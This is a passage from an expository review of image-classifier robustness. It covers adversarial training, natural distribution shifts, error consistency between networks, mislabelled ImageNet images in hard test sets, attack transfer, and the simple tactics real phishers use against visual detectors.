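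Adversarial training did better on videos. Taori and colleagues grouped neighbouring frames that look alike to a person and counted a network's worst answer in each group. On two such collections, adversarially trained networks had average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. Training against tiny crafted changes therefore also reduces the damage from tiny natural ones, similar to the camera noise that made a network briefly label a pen a "revolver". We would expect a shared cure here on Ford and colleagues' view, because both kinds of error lie close to an image the network gets right.

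Even here, adversarial training hurt accuracy more than it helped. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points on one video collection and −0.7 on the other. Their accuracy fell less between the typical frame and the worst one, but it started lower.

More training data was the only treatment that helped on several natural shifts, and its effects were small and uneven. One network trained on 300 million extra pictures reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but another trained on the same pictures was slightly less robust than its accuracy predicted. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet. These were less accurate but no less robust than their accuracy predicted, so the number of pictures alone does not seem to determine robustness.

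Variety may matter more. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which can match a picture to written class names without training on ImageNet's labelled pictures. Used this way, the CLIP models reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. CLIP differs from earlier networks in its data and training method, and it had no chance to learn shortcuts specific to ImageNet, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these produced the gain.

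*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that on many natural shifts, networks with higher ordinary accuracy are also more accurate on the new images, and the relation is nearly linear. It contrasts this with perturbation attacks, where ordinarily trained networks usually have little or no robustness and several special training methods provide some. A developer who improves ordinary accuracy can therefore expect fewer errors on new photographs, but has no similar reason to expect resistance to attack.

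### Attacks on unfamiliar images

Taori and colleagues measured attacks and natural shifts separately. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, combined them by attacking images unlike the training data. They tested 706 networks, nearly all trained against perturbation attacks, on new photographs and on images with 15 kinds of corruption. They then attacked those images, and also tried six attacks that were not used in training.

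When attacks started from unfamiliar images instead of familiar ones, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against l∞ changes and 27 points for ImageNet networks. Under most shifts, networks that were more accurate under attack on familiar images were also more accurate under attack on unfamiliar ones, with an $R^2$ above 0.9. Clean accuracy had no evident relation to accuracy under attack on unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10 networks, and only a weak one for ImageNet networks.

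Li and colleagues conclude that further gains from present methods bring diminishing returns, because the most robust networks lose the most. Their best CIFAR-10 network fell from 70.7% to 44.4% under attack, a loss of 26.3 points, while one of the weakest fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, a loss of 18. But the best network kept a slightly larger share of its robustness, 63% against 58%. The low trend on ImageNet is a more serious problem. If it continued, a network that withstood every attack on familiar pictures would withstand only about 43% of attacks on shifted ones. This estimate is rough at best, because it extends the trend well beyond any existing network.

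They also tested whether two methods that ranked highly for accuracy on corrupted images protect against attacks. The table compares these methods with adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. "Shifted images" gives equal weight to new photographs and corrupted images. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Network | Clean images | Shifted images | Familiar images under attack |
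|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck, designed for corruptions | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| PLAT, designed for corruptions (ResNet-18) | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% |
| PGD adversarial training (ResNet-18) | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% |
| Most robust network in the comparison | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% |

PLAT and the third network both use the ResNet-18 design. PLAT was almost 16 points more accurate on shifted images, yet the attack fooled it nearly every time.

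This result is consistent with the view that mistakes in noise and crafted attacks come from the same errors, because the flat-boundary formula predicts something similar. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image an l2 distance of 1.74. Even if a model misclassifies only one in a million noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the formula implies an error about 0.48 from the image, usually well within the attack's reach. The view is therefore less encouraging as practical advice than the phrase "shared cause" implies.

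Training against one attack did not reliably protect against others, either. Resistance to l∞ changes was almost unrelated to resistance to an attack that bends the image by moving its pixels slightly. The most robust network in the table averaged 35.8% accuracy across the six new attacks, about half its accuracy under the attack used in its training. This weakens any argument that crafted attacks are one kind of error with one cure. Adversarial training seems mainly to cure the errors used in training and others close to them.

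Among adversarially trained networks, extra training images, real or synthetic, raised accuracy under attack on both familiar and shifted images, as did newer designs. Larger networks also improved, but their gains against unfamiliar attacks were much smaller than their gains against familiar ones predicted.

### What adversarial training gains and loses

Liu and colleagues compared training methods within each of several network designs, so differences between designs don't confound the comparison. From tests of 55 ImageNet models, they conclude that resistance to attack trades off against accuracy on natural shifts. The table shows their results for ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network. The pre-trained version was trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet.

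| Test images | Ordinary training | Pre-trained | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 84.3% | 86.6% | 78.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 41.3% | 59.8% | 14.1% |
| ObjectNet | 27.1% | 30.6% | 17.7% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 53.5% | 64.2% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black and white sketches) | 40.1% | 49.9% | 45.1% |
| Stylized ImageNet (altered textures) | 23.9% | 24.9% | 25.2% |

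Pre-training improved accuracy on every set. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs and lowered it sharply on ImageNet-A, but raised it on paintings, sketches and pictures with altered textures. Taori and colleagues had seen a similar gain on ImageNet-R, where one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

The gains come on images that keep an object's shape but lose its texture. A cartoon cat has the outline of a cat but not its fur, so a network that relies on fine texture will often miss it. Liu and colleagues argue that adversarial training teaches features that depend more on shape and agree better with human vision, but that these features carry over poorly to unfamiliar photographs. In shortcut-learning terms, adversarial training weakens one shortcut, texture, and leaves others in place. There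 is no obvious reason it would stop a network from associating snow with shovels, since an attacker limited to tiny changes can't remove the snow.

Much of the fall on ImageNet-A from 41.3% to 14.1% may come from lower accuracy in general rather than from direct harm. Taori and colleagues found that, for models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same classes came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A method that lowers ordinary accuracy by a few points will therefore show a much larger drop on ImageNet-A, even if it does no direct harm there.

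Two other networks in Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Swin-S, a vision transformer that had been adversarially trained, and ViT-B, an older vision transformer with ordinary training, both scored 75.8% on the ImageNet validation set. On ImageNet-A, Swin-S scored 10.6%, only slightly below ViT-B's 11.4%. Neither belongs to the family of networks used to filter the ImageNet-A photographs. This is only one pair of networks, and their designs differ, but the result suggests that adversarial training has little effect on mistakes like those in ImageNet-A beyond lowering accuracy in general.

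The trade-off is also less uniform than Liu and colleagues' summary implies. Adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-L's average score across their ten natural and synthetic test sets from 51.0% to 44.4%, but raised ViT-B's from 35.8% to 39.1%. ViT-B did much better on renditions and sketches and lost only a little elsewhere. Its score after ordinary training on ImageNet alone was fairly poor, which left more room for improvement.

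### Progress up to 2026

Scores on ImageNet-A have risen a lot since its makers began testing networks in 2019. In 2023, Liu and colleagues measured 61.0% for a large Swin transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, and Taesiri and colleagues measured 71% for CLIP. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the graduate students who built the set would score about 90%. The strongest models since 2023 may have come closer to that score.

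For perturbation attacks, the usual reference is *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences. It scores each network with AutoAttack, but also accepts results from outsiders who design a stronger attack on a particular defence, because new defences might otherwise adapt to AutoAttack. Li and colleagues compared networks on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, using a faster attack that gives similar results to AutoAttack. They measured an accuracy under attack of 52.6% for TRADES, an adversarial training method from 2019, and 70.7% for the best network of 2023. The 2024 study of scaling laws raised the record to 73.71%.

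ImageNet is harder to defend. With a limit of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 limit, Liu and colleagues achieved a little over 60% using an adversarially trained Swin transformer.

Large multimodal models, which take pictures and text and reply in text, complicate the comparison because they do not choose from a fixed list of classes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues tested several on ordinary photographs from 625 ImageNet classes. The scores depended heavily on how the researchers turned replies into labels. One model, LLaVA-OneVision, scored 43.4% when it had to name one of 1,000 listed classes exactly, 52.7% when a program matched its answer to the most similar class name, and 62.0% when it could describe the picture freely before the matching. Models scored even higher on multiple-choice questions with four options.

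GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached 76.4% with the most favourable of these methods apart from multiple choice. EVA-02, a much more specialised vision network trained on ImageNet labels, reached 90.1%. After Kisel and colleagues corrected the labels, GPT-4o scored 82.4% and EVA-02 scored 90.0%. GPT-4o's general ability with pictures and language had therefore not made it the better ImageNet classifier, although newer models may have caught up. Any score for a multimodal model on ImageNet-A would need the same care, since changing the scoring method can affect the result more than a year of progress in the models does.

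Resistance to crafted images is even harder to measure in such models. If the weights are secret, a tester has to attack the model as a black box, and a low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak. Attacks on open models avoid this problem, and they can still fool CLIP despite its gains on unfamiliar photographs.

On these figures, scale has reduced intrinsic errors faster than vulnerability to attack. The error rate on ImageNet-A fell from about 98% for ResNet-50 to 29% for CLIP, a factor of more than three. The error rate on CIFAR-10 under attack fell from 47.4% in 2019 to 26.3% in 2024, a factor of less than two, even though developers had trained all of those networks specifically to resist attack. More data and larger networks often reduce intrinsic errors without any special method, but they help against attacks mainly when developers combine them with adversarial training.

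However, the two rates of progress are not strictly comparable. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, while ImageNet-A has full-sized photographs in 200. More importantly, ImageNet-A is a fixed collection of ResNet-50's errors, while an attack is run anew on each model to find that model's own errors.

A fairer comparison would repeat the search for both kinds of error with each new model. For intrinsic errors, it would measure the share of a large stock of photographs that remains after filtering. For ResNet-50 and the dragonflies from iNaturalist, that share was about 11%, including any pictures with wrong labels. If it fell quickly from one generation of models to the next while attacks kept succeeding, that would be much stronger evidence that scale cures intrinsic errors but not vulnerability to attacks.

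## Whether errors shared by many models show shared weaknesses

If one network misclassifies a photograph, the cause may be an accident of its training, such as its random starting weights. An accident in one network can't explain an error shared by many networks with different designs and training. This is why the low ImageNet-A scores of networks that weren't used to select its images matter so much to the case for studying unaltered images, and why Li tested hard background pairings on held-out classifiers.

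But networks can also share an error because the image's label is wrong. If someone has labelled a photograph of a suspension bridge "pier", every network that answers "suspension bridge" is scored as wrong. A test set built from images that many networks get wrong may therefore include some that they recognise correctly.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate networks agree on most images even if their mistakes are unrelated, because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. They call the result *error consistency*. Let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the accuracies of two networks. If their mistakes are independent, the expected share of images on which both are right or both are wrong is

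$$c_{exp} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

If $c_{obs}$ is the share actually observed, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Kappa is 1 if the networks fail on exactly the same images, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose two networks each label 90% of images correctly. By chance they would agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of images. If they actually agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.67. The table shows this example for 100 images.

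| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 81 | 18 | 1 |
| Observed | 87 | 6 | 7 |

The networks share seven errors instead of one, a much larger difference than the one between 82% and 94% suggests.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa can't reach 1 when two networks differ in accuracy. Suppose one network is right on 90% of images and the other on 60%. Even if the weaker network misses every image that the stronger one misses, they agree on only 70%. Chance agreement is 58%, so kappa can't exceed (0.70 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.29.

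Kappa also ignores which wrong answers the networks give. If one network labels a dog "cat" and another labels it "sofa", this counts as agreement. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) describes another measure, misclassification agreement, which takes only the images both systems get wrong and measures how often they choose the same wrong class, with the same correction for chance. This should be a better test for a shared shortcut. Two networks that associate snow with shovels would both label a snowy scene "shovel", whereas two networks that can't recognize a blurred picture might guess differently.

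### Networks compared with people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared 16 convolutional networks with human volunteers, who saw each image for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 broad classes, such as "car" or "dog". The tests used ordinary photographs, line drawings, black silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

In all three tests on altered pictures, the networks were more consistent with each other than people were. The highest kappa, 0.79, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on line drawings, although these networks have different designs and very different depths. On the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. The average was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between ResNet-50 and a person.

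Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these networks very probably recognise objects in different ways. Part of the gap may arise because people were more accurate, which limits how high kappa can be. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, so kappa could reach only about 0.56 for a typical pair of person and network. But a kappa near zero is far below any such limit.

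High agreement between networks is harder to interpret. Two systems that work in the same way should make similar errors, but systems that work differently can too. All the networks had also learned from ImageNet, so they could have picked up the same misleading cues from it.

Newer networks are still quite unlike people by this measure. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduces a test set for models trained on huge collections of web images, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. These are higher than the figures from the 2020 tests, but the pictures are different, so the increase doesn't show that models have become more like people.

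### Easy and impossible images

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, examined whether a network's design affects which images it gets wrong. They trained variants of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, usually changing one thing at a time, such as the design, the order of the training images or the random starting weights. All the networks were between 66% and 71% accurate. Kappa, which measures how much two networks agree beyond chance on which images they get wrong, was about 0.7 whatever the researchers changed. Changing the design affected the mistakes hardly more than the tiny random variations in a graphics processor's arithmetic did.

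Thirteen of these networks got the same 48.2% of the validation images right and the same 14.3% wrong. If every image had been equally difficult and the networks had made mistakes independently, all thirteen would have been right on about 0.8% of images and all wrong on about one in four million.

Meding and colleagues then tested eleven networks chosen to be as different as possible, including CLIP, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. At least ten of the eleven were right on 46.0% of images, which the researchers call "trivial", and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%, which they call "impossible".

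When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, kappa fell sharply, and for many pairs of networks it was close to zero. Removing images on which all the networks agree lowers kappa by itself, and with only two networks it would leave nothing but disagreements. This effect should be small with eleven or thirteen networks, so the fall suggests that these networks do not all draw the same boundaries between classes. They agree mainly because some images are easy and others are hard for almost any network.

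When shown one trivial and one impossible image, volunteers correctly picked the one that was easier for a network 81% of the time. In a second experiment, volunteers described the images. Average network accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main category and 37% on those without one, and 61% on images with a normal presentation and 34% on those with a very odd one. An odd viewpoint is a fair test of a network, but an image with several objects and no main one is unfair because the image doesn't determine which object the label refers to.

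*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports a similar concentration of errors in medical images. Every model it tested misclassified the same 823 pictures of skin lesions, whereas about 0 to 3 would be expected if all pictures were equally likely to be misclassified. This overlap is too large to be chance, but it could come from ambiguous pictures or from faults that the models share because of similar designs or training data. To help distinguish these explanations, the researchers compared the models' answers with dermatologists' assessments of the difficult cases.

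Meding and colleagues considered a third explanation, wrong labels, but gave it only a minor role. They identified wrong labels with a program that flags suspicious ones. People have since relabelled all the validation images from scratch, and the results suggest that wrong labels play a larger role.

### Wrong labels among the shared errors

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes the new labels, called ReImageNet. Trained annotators drew a box around each object that a person would notice at once and recorded which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes it belonged to. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the classes. Some corrections were obvious, like changing "pier" to "suspension bridge". Others needed research. The annotators changed one snake's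 label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used these labels to check the images that networks fail on. The study treats each group of networks as a failure screen, which selects an image only if every network in the group disagrees with the original label. Adversarial filtration relies on this kind of screen. Guo counts an original label as wrong if its class is not among the objects the annotators marked, and excludes the 2% of images they were unsure about.

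| Networks that must all fail | Images let through | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| None (all images) | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5% | 27.6% |
| Three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| 66 networks trained on ImageNet labels | 3.8% | 61% |

Each time the share of images that pass the screen halves, the share of wrong labels among them rises by a factor of about 1.4. The strictest screen let through 1,892 images, and the annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of them. Besides the 61% with wrong labels, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects.

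For 71% of the images, at least one of the 66 networks named something that was in the picture. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no network named correctly. These are the images that someone building a difficult test set wants.

A simple formula explains why wrong labels accumulate. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels among all images, $f$ the share of images that a screen lets through and $c$ the share of mislabelled images that it lets through. The share of wrong labels among the images that get through is then

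$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

For the strictest screen, $f$ is 1,833 out of 48,912 images with a decided label, or 3.75%. Solving for $c$ gives

$$c = \frac{\theta f}{\pi} = \frac{0.61 \times 0.0375}{0.111} \approx 0.21$$

The same calculation for correctly labelled images gives

$$\frac{(1-\theta)f}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.39 \times 0.0375}{0.889} \approx 0.016$$

So about a fifth of the mislabelled images get through, but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones do. This roughly 12-fold difference is enough to make mislabelled images a majority of those that get through, even though only 11% of all the images are mislabelled.

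Guo fitted a curve to many such screens, relating the share of images a screen lets through to the share of those with wrong labels. In the earlier study, all thirteen of Meding and colleagues' networks missed the same 14.3% of the validation images, and the curve estimates that about 37% of these have wrong labels. For the 11.5% missed by all eleven of their very different networks, the estimate is about 40%. Wrong labels therefore probably account for a large minority of the "impossible" images.

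Testing the networks again does not separate difficult images from mislabelled ones, because a network that has correctly recognised a mislabelled object will also repeat its "wrong" answer. When Guo tested the 66 networks on eight new random crops of each image that had passed the strictest screen, the networks chose the original label only 0.7% of the time. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured how often models repeated a wrong answer after the image was changed. In one set of tests, they repeated 61% of the wrong answers that at least three quarters of the other models had also given, but only 27% of those that at most a quarter had given. In a second set, the figures were 19% and 6%. The paper warns that this result does not establish whether the labels are correct.

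### Errors that wrong labels hide

About four fifths of the mislabelled images failed the strictest screen, which means that at least one of the 66 networks predicted the same wrong label that the image had been given. Some of these matches may be luck, but networks can also learn labelling mistakes from the training images.

Results from Volkov and colleagues fit this explanation. On pictures with one valid class and a correct original label, the specialised network EVA-02 was right 96.9% of the time and GPT-5.4, a multimodal model, 80.9%. Where the original label was wrong, EVA-02 gave the correct class only 35.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 46.1%. The mislabelled pictures are also harder, since both models did much worse on them, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why EVA-02 fell behind GPT-5.4. EVA-02 had trained on ImageNet's labels and may have learned some of their mistakes.

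If all networks learned to label sidewinders "Saharan horned viper", they would share a real error, but it would match the original labels and so count as correct. Wrong labels can therefore hide shared weaknesses as well as make networks appear to share weaknesses they don't have.

### How reliable the new labels are

The 61% depends on how accurate the new labels are. Guo also used ReaL, an earlier relabelling of the same images, which gave 15.7% wrong labels overall and 69% among the images that all 66 networks misclassified. The pattern is the same, but the two relabellings often differ on individual images. The original label is wrong according to both on 3,008 images, and according to only one on another 6,850.

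The use of models in relabelling is a more serious concern. ReImageNet's annotators could see boxes suggested by an object detector and the 20 classes that a version of CLIP ranked as most likely. ReaL's raters could only accept or reject classes that models had proposed. If many networks make the same mistake and an annotator accepts their answer, a real shared error is wrongly counted as a mistake in the original label. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have influenced their annotators.

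Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to look again at difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, this time with several unnamed predictions beside each picture. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. They may have been correcting mistakes, or a plausible suggestion may have persuaded them. Any such influence would make the 61% too high, but none of these studies measures by how much.

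Guo found some support in the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2, using labels from a different team of annotators. This team rejected 11.9% of the dataset's own labels overall, but 67% of those on the 726 images that all 66 networks missed. Guo's curve had predicted 46%, so it is not a reliable guide to new collections. These annotators had also started from classes suggested by models, so the result doesn't remove the concern that models influenced their judgments. Other researchers can't yet check the calculations because Guo has not released the code and data.

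Images with several valid labels can also make networks seem to share a weakness. Earlier work found that networks were 11 to 14 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet validation images. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) attribute much of this drop to ImageNetV2 having more images with several valid labels. They tested 315 networks. For an image with $k$ valid labels, they compared each network's top $k$ answers with all $k$ labels instead of just one. This greatly reduced the accuracy gap between the two sets.

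### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

These problems affect some difficult test sets more than others. Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from images that a version of CLIP got wrong in all 324 crops they tried. It contains 10,980 images, about half of them from ImageNet itself. They also removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

Guo's estimate is about twice as high. The study matched ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet pictures to the originals and found 5,464 with a settled new label. For 32% of them, none of the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts was correct. A volunteer who hadn't seen any model's answers also checked 200 images from the other sources, which include sketches and ObjectNet photographs. Of the 143 the volunteer could judge, 41% had wrong labels. This figure may be too high, because ObjectNet's labels come from how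 the photographs were staged, and a correct label can look wrong if the object is hard to recognise.

Trying many crops of each image removes most of the correctly labelled images from the set of errors. Among the images that a ResNet-50 initially misclassified, at least one crop gave the original label for 90% of the correctly labelled images and 78% of the mislabelled ones, where the crop perhaps framed a similar object. The mislabelled images were therefore 2.2 times as likely to remain (22% versus 10%).

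ImageNet-Hard is still useful for comparing models despite its wrong labels. On the images from its ImageNet half that do contain an ImageNet class, the most accurate of Guo's 103 models scored 64.3% with the original labels and 65.3% with the corrected ones. The score changed little because the corrections added credit for some answers and removed it for others. The rankings hardly changed either, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. But any one failure on ImageNet-Hard is weak evidence of a fault in a network unless someone has checked the label.

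ImageNet-A has far fewer wrong labels. The same volunteer checked 200 of its pictures and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 that could be decided (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole. The other 60 were unclear. The error rate for all 200 would be 7% if those 60 labels were all correct and 37% if they were all wrong. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 pictures, or 5.8%, have wrong labels, based on cases where GPT-5.4 and another strong model agreed with each other but not with the label.

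The manual check by Hendrycks and colleagues is probably one reason for the difference. Guo applied an approximate version of their automatic filter to validation images from the same 200 classes. Labels were wrong for 6.5% of all these images and 24.1% of those that passed the filter. The filter alone would therefore have raised the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-A. But ImageNet-A's candidate images came from other sources, so this comparison can't measure exactly how many wrong labels the manual check removed.

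The best of Guo's models scored 91.5% on a random sample of 600 ImageNet-A pictures, a score that would be hard to reach if many more than a tenth of the labels were wrong. Most of the errors that older networks shared on ImageNet-A were therefore real mistakes rather than faults in the labels, but better networks now avoid most of them.

### Shared mistakes that remain after checking

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, tested one very accurate vision transformer on about 20,000 ImageNet validation images that an earlier team had given multiple labels. The network still appeared to make 676 mistakes, and a panel of five researchers reviewed all of them.

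The panel decided that 298 of the 676, or 44%, were not clear mistakes, because the answer was correct or debatable or the original label had a problem. In one case the network had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no other obvious sign of being one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, then searched for pictures of that city's taxis and found the same model of car with the same style of number plate.

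The panel rated about 154 of the 378 remaining mistakes (40.7%) as major, meaning that a person who knew the class definitions would find the answer obviously wrong. For example, the network labelled pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". These major mistakes were 23% of the original 676. In most of the 378, the network confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog. The panel attributed 13.8% of the 378 to misleading cues, the kind of error that shortcut learning predicts, but it judged the causes by eye.

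Vasudevan and colleagues then built a test set, ImageNet-M, from 68 major mistakes that several of the best models had made. The panel's standards were partly subjective, but these images are much better evidence of shared weaknesses than the raw list of errors, because people checked each one and found the models' answers obviously wrong.

Guo provides a larger test of the same kind. It began with 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 networks got wrong, and kept the 444 that show only the labelled class according to both ReImageNet and ReaL. Guo then tested 36 models that were not used to select the images, including CLIP models and networks trained on much larger datasets. Their average accuracy was 44% on the 444 images, compared with 79% on the whole validation set.

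This is good evidence that networks share real weaknesses. Two groups of annotators had confirmed the labels, each picture had only one valid class, and the 36 models had learned in different ways from the 66 used to choose the images. The best of the 36 reached 70%, so some models have overcome much of the difficulty. But the result does not identify the weaknesses. That would take experiments that change one cue at a time, like Li's background tests.

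### Transfer of perturbation attacks

Wrong labels are much less of a problem when researchers test whether perturbation attacks transfer. They can start from a photograph that two networks both label correctly and find a small change that makes the first network misclassify it. If the second network also misclassifies the altered copy, a wrong label on the original can't explain the shared error. The change must be small enough to leave the content intact, and some published attacks have not met this condition.

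*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su et al., 2018) found that most of these attacks transferred only within a family of networks, such as ResNets of different depths. Errors on unaltered photographs often transfer more widely, as the low scores of other families on ImageNet-A showed. The difference may arise because a perturbation attack moves an image only a short distance towards one network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary may lie elsewhere.

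Later work showed that transfer depends heavily on the attack. Nakkiran's attacks hardly ever transferred because they were designed to fool only one network. An attacker who wanted transfer could search for a change that fooled several networks at once. The hidden features that Ilyas and colleagues describe may explain why some attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar images can learn many of the same features, whereas an attack that exploits a blind spot in one network's weights should not transfer.

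Meding and colleagues suggest that a new design may have the same vulnerabilities as older ones, because networks trained on the same images tend to make similar decisions. But their results support this only in part, since many pairs of networks made almost unrelated errors once the trivial and impossible images were removed. If decision boundaries differ that much on images of medium difficulty, it is less surprising that many attacks fail to transfer from one family of networks to another.

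When an altered image fools one network but not a second, an attacker who repeats the search on the second network can usually find a different small change that fools it, unless its developers have trained it to resist such attacks. Two networks can therefore be equally vulnerable to perturbation attacks even if no altered image fools both.

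## Attacks and ordinary failures in deployed systems

An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could compute a pattern that fools the car's network, print it and stick it on the sign. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that it would be much easier to knock the sign over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and against any network.

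Their argument is about motives and costs, which laboratory experiments mostly leave out. A researcher who fools a network shows that an attack is possible, but to learn which errors do harm, we also need to know what people with something to gain actually do and how systems fail when nobody is trying to fool them.

### Cheap ways to cause a mistake

Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing and misleading signs even without attacks. Signs blow over in the wind or are missing from junctions that need them, and shops sell T-shirts printed with speed limit signs. A car has to stay safe when its classifier is wrong about a sign, whatever the cause. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny changes better but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

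They apply similar reasoning to two other attacks from the literature. A driver could alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person may review the photograph and read the plate correctly. Making the plate unreadable works against both the camera and the reviewer. Someone could also alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, but a bank clerk looking at the image would see the difference and reverse the payment. An attack that fools only the machine is therefore less useful than an ordinary forgery when a person can check the machine's answer.

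To see what people do in practice, Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for users who had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that detects hot dogs. Pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume had all worked. The granola bar and the traffic cone amount to a test set attack because nobody altered them, whereas someone had to dress up the dachshund. The users could not see inside the network and presumably had no special training.

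This is weak evidence about serious attackers, because people post only their successes and nobody gained anything beyond amusement. Video pirates and spammers do have a motive, and they also make large, obvious changes. But in 2018 most of the case still rested on reasoning about what an attacker would prefer.

### What phishers do

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or another company to get visitors to type in their passwords. Some detectors compare a screenshot of the page, or just the logo in it, with those of known brands, and raise an alarm if a page that looks like PayPal's has a different address. Phishers lose victims when a detector blocks a page, so they have a reason to fool it.

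In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that companies therefore give low priority to defences against the attacks in research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example or gradient calculations. The search doesn't cover incidents reported after 2022.

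The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector was in daily use. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked at 100 of the remaining pages and tried to infer what had caused the uncertainty. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts.

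| Apparent tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tactics. Apruzzese and colleagues remark that people have known these techniques for decades.

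The table can't show whether the phishers were trying to fool the detector. A blurry logo may be a deliberate disguise or just a bad copy, and as Yuan and colleagues note, only the person who made the page could say which. The page is a crafted attack if the phisher blurred the logo to get past the detector. If the phisher only wanted to fool people and copied the logo badly, the detector made an intrinsic error, even though a criminal made the page.

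The sample may also leave out the most successful attacks. The researchers saw these pages because the detector was uncertain about them, so a perturbation attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless would have kept that page out of the sample. Yuan and colleagues, however, describe the 9,000 pages as ones the detector missed, which is a stronger claim than uncertainty. Apruzzese and colleagues leave open whether real attackers compute gradients, writing in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

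Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, found similar tactics in a much larger collection of 451,514 real phishing pages, which they gathered from July 2021 to July 2023. They tested seven detectors on all or part of the collection and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some phishers had removed the logo or changed its colour. One page had "FACEBOOK" where the real site uses lowercase. Other pages lacked the login form that one stage of a detector looks for.

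Most of these detectors came from research papers, and the phishers probably did not have them in mind, so a failure doesn't prove that someone designed the page to evade them. Some of the weaknesses had nothing to do with attackers. Several detectors compare pages with a fixed list of logos, which goes out of date when companies redesign their websites. Another detector, PhishZoo, flagged 78.25% of the phishing pages but also 93.2% of the harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

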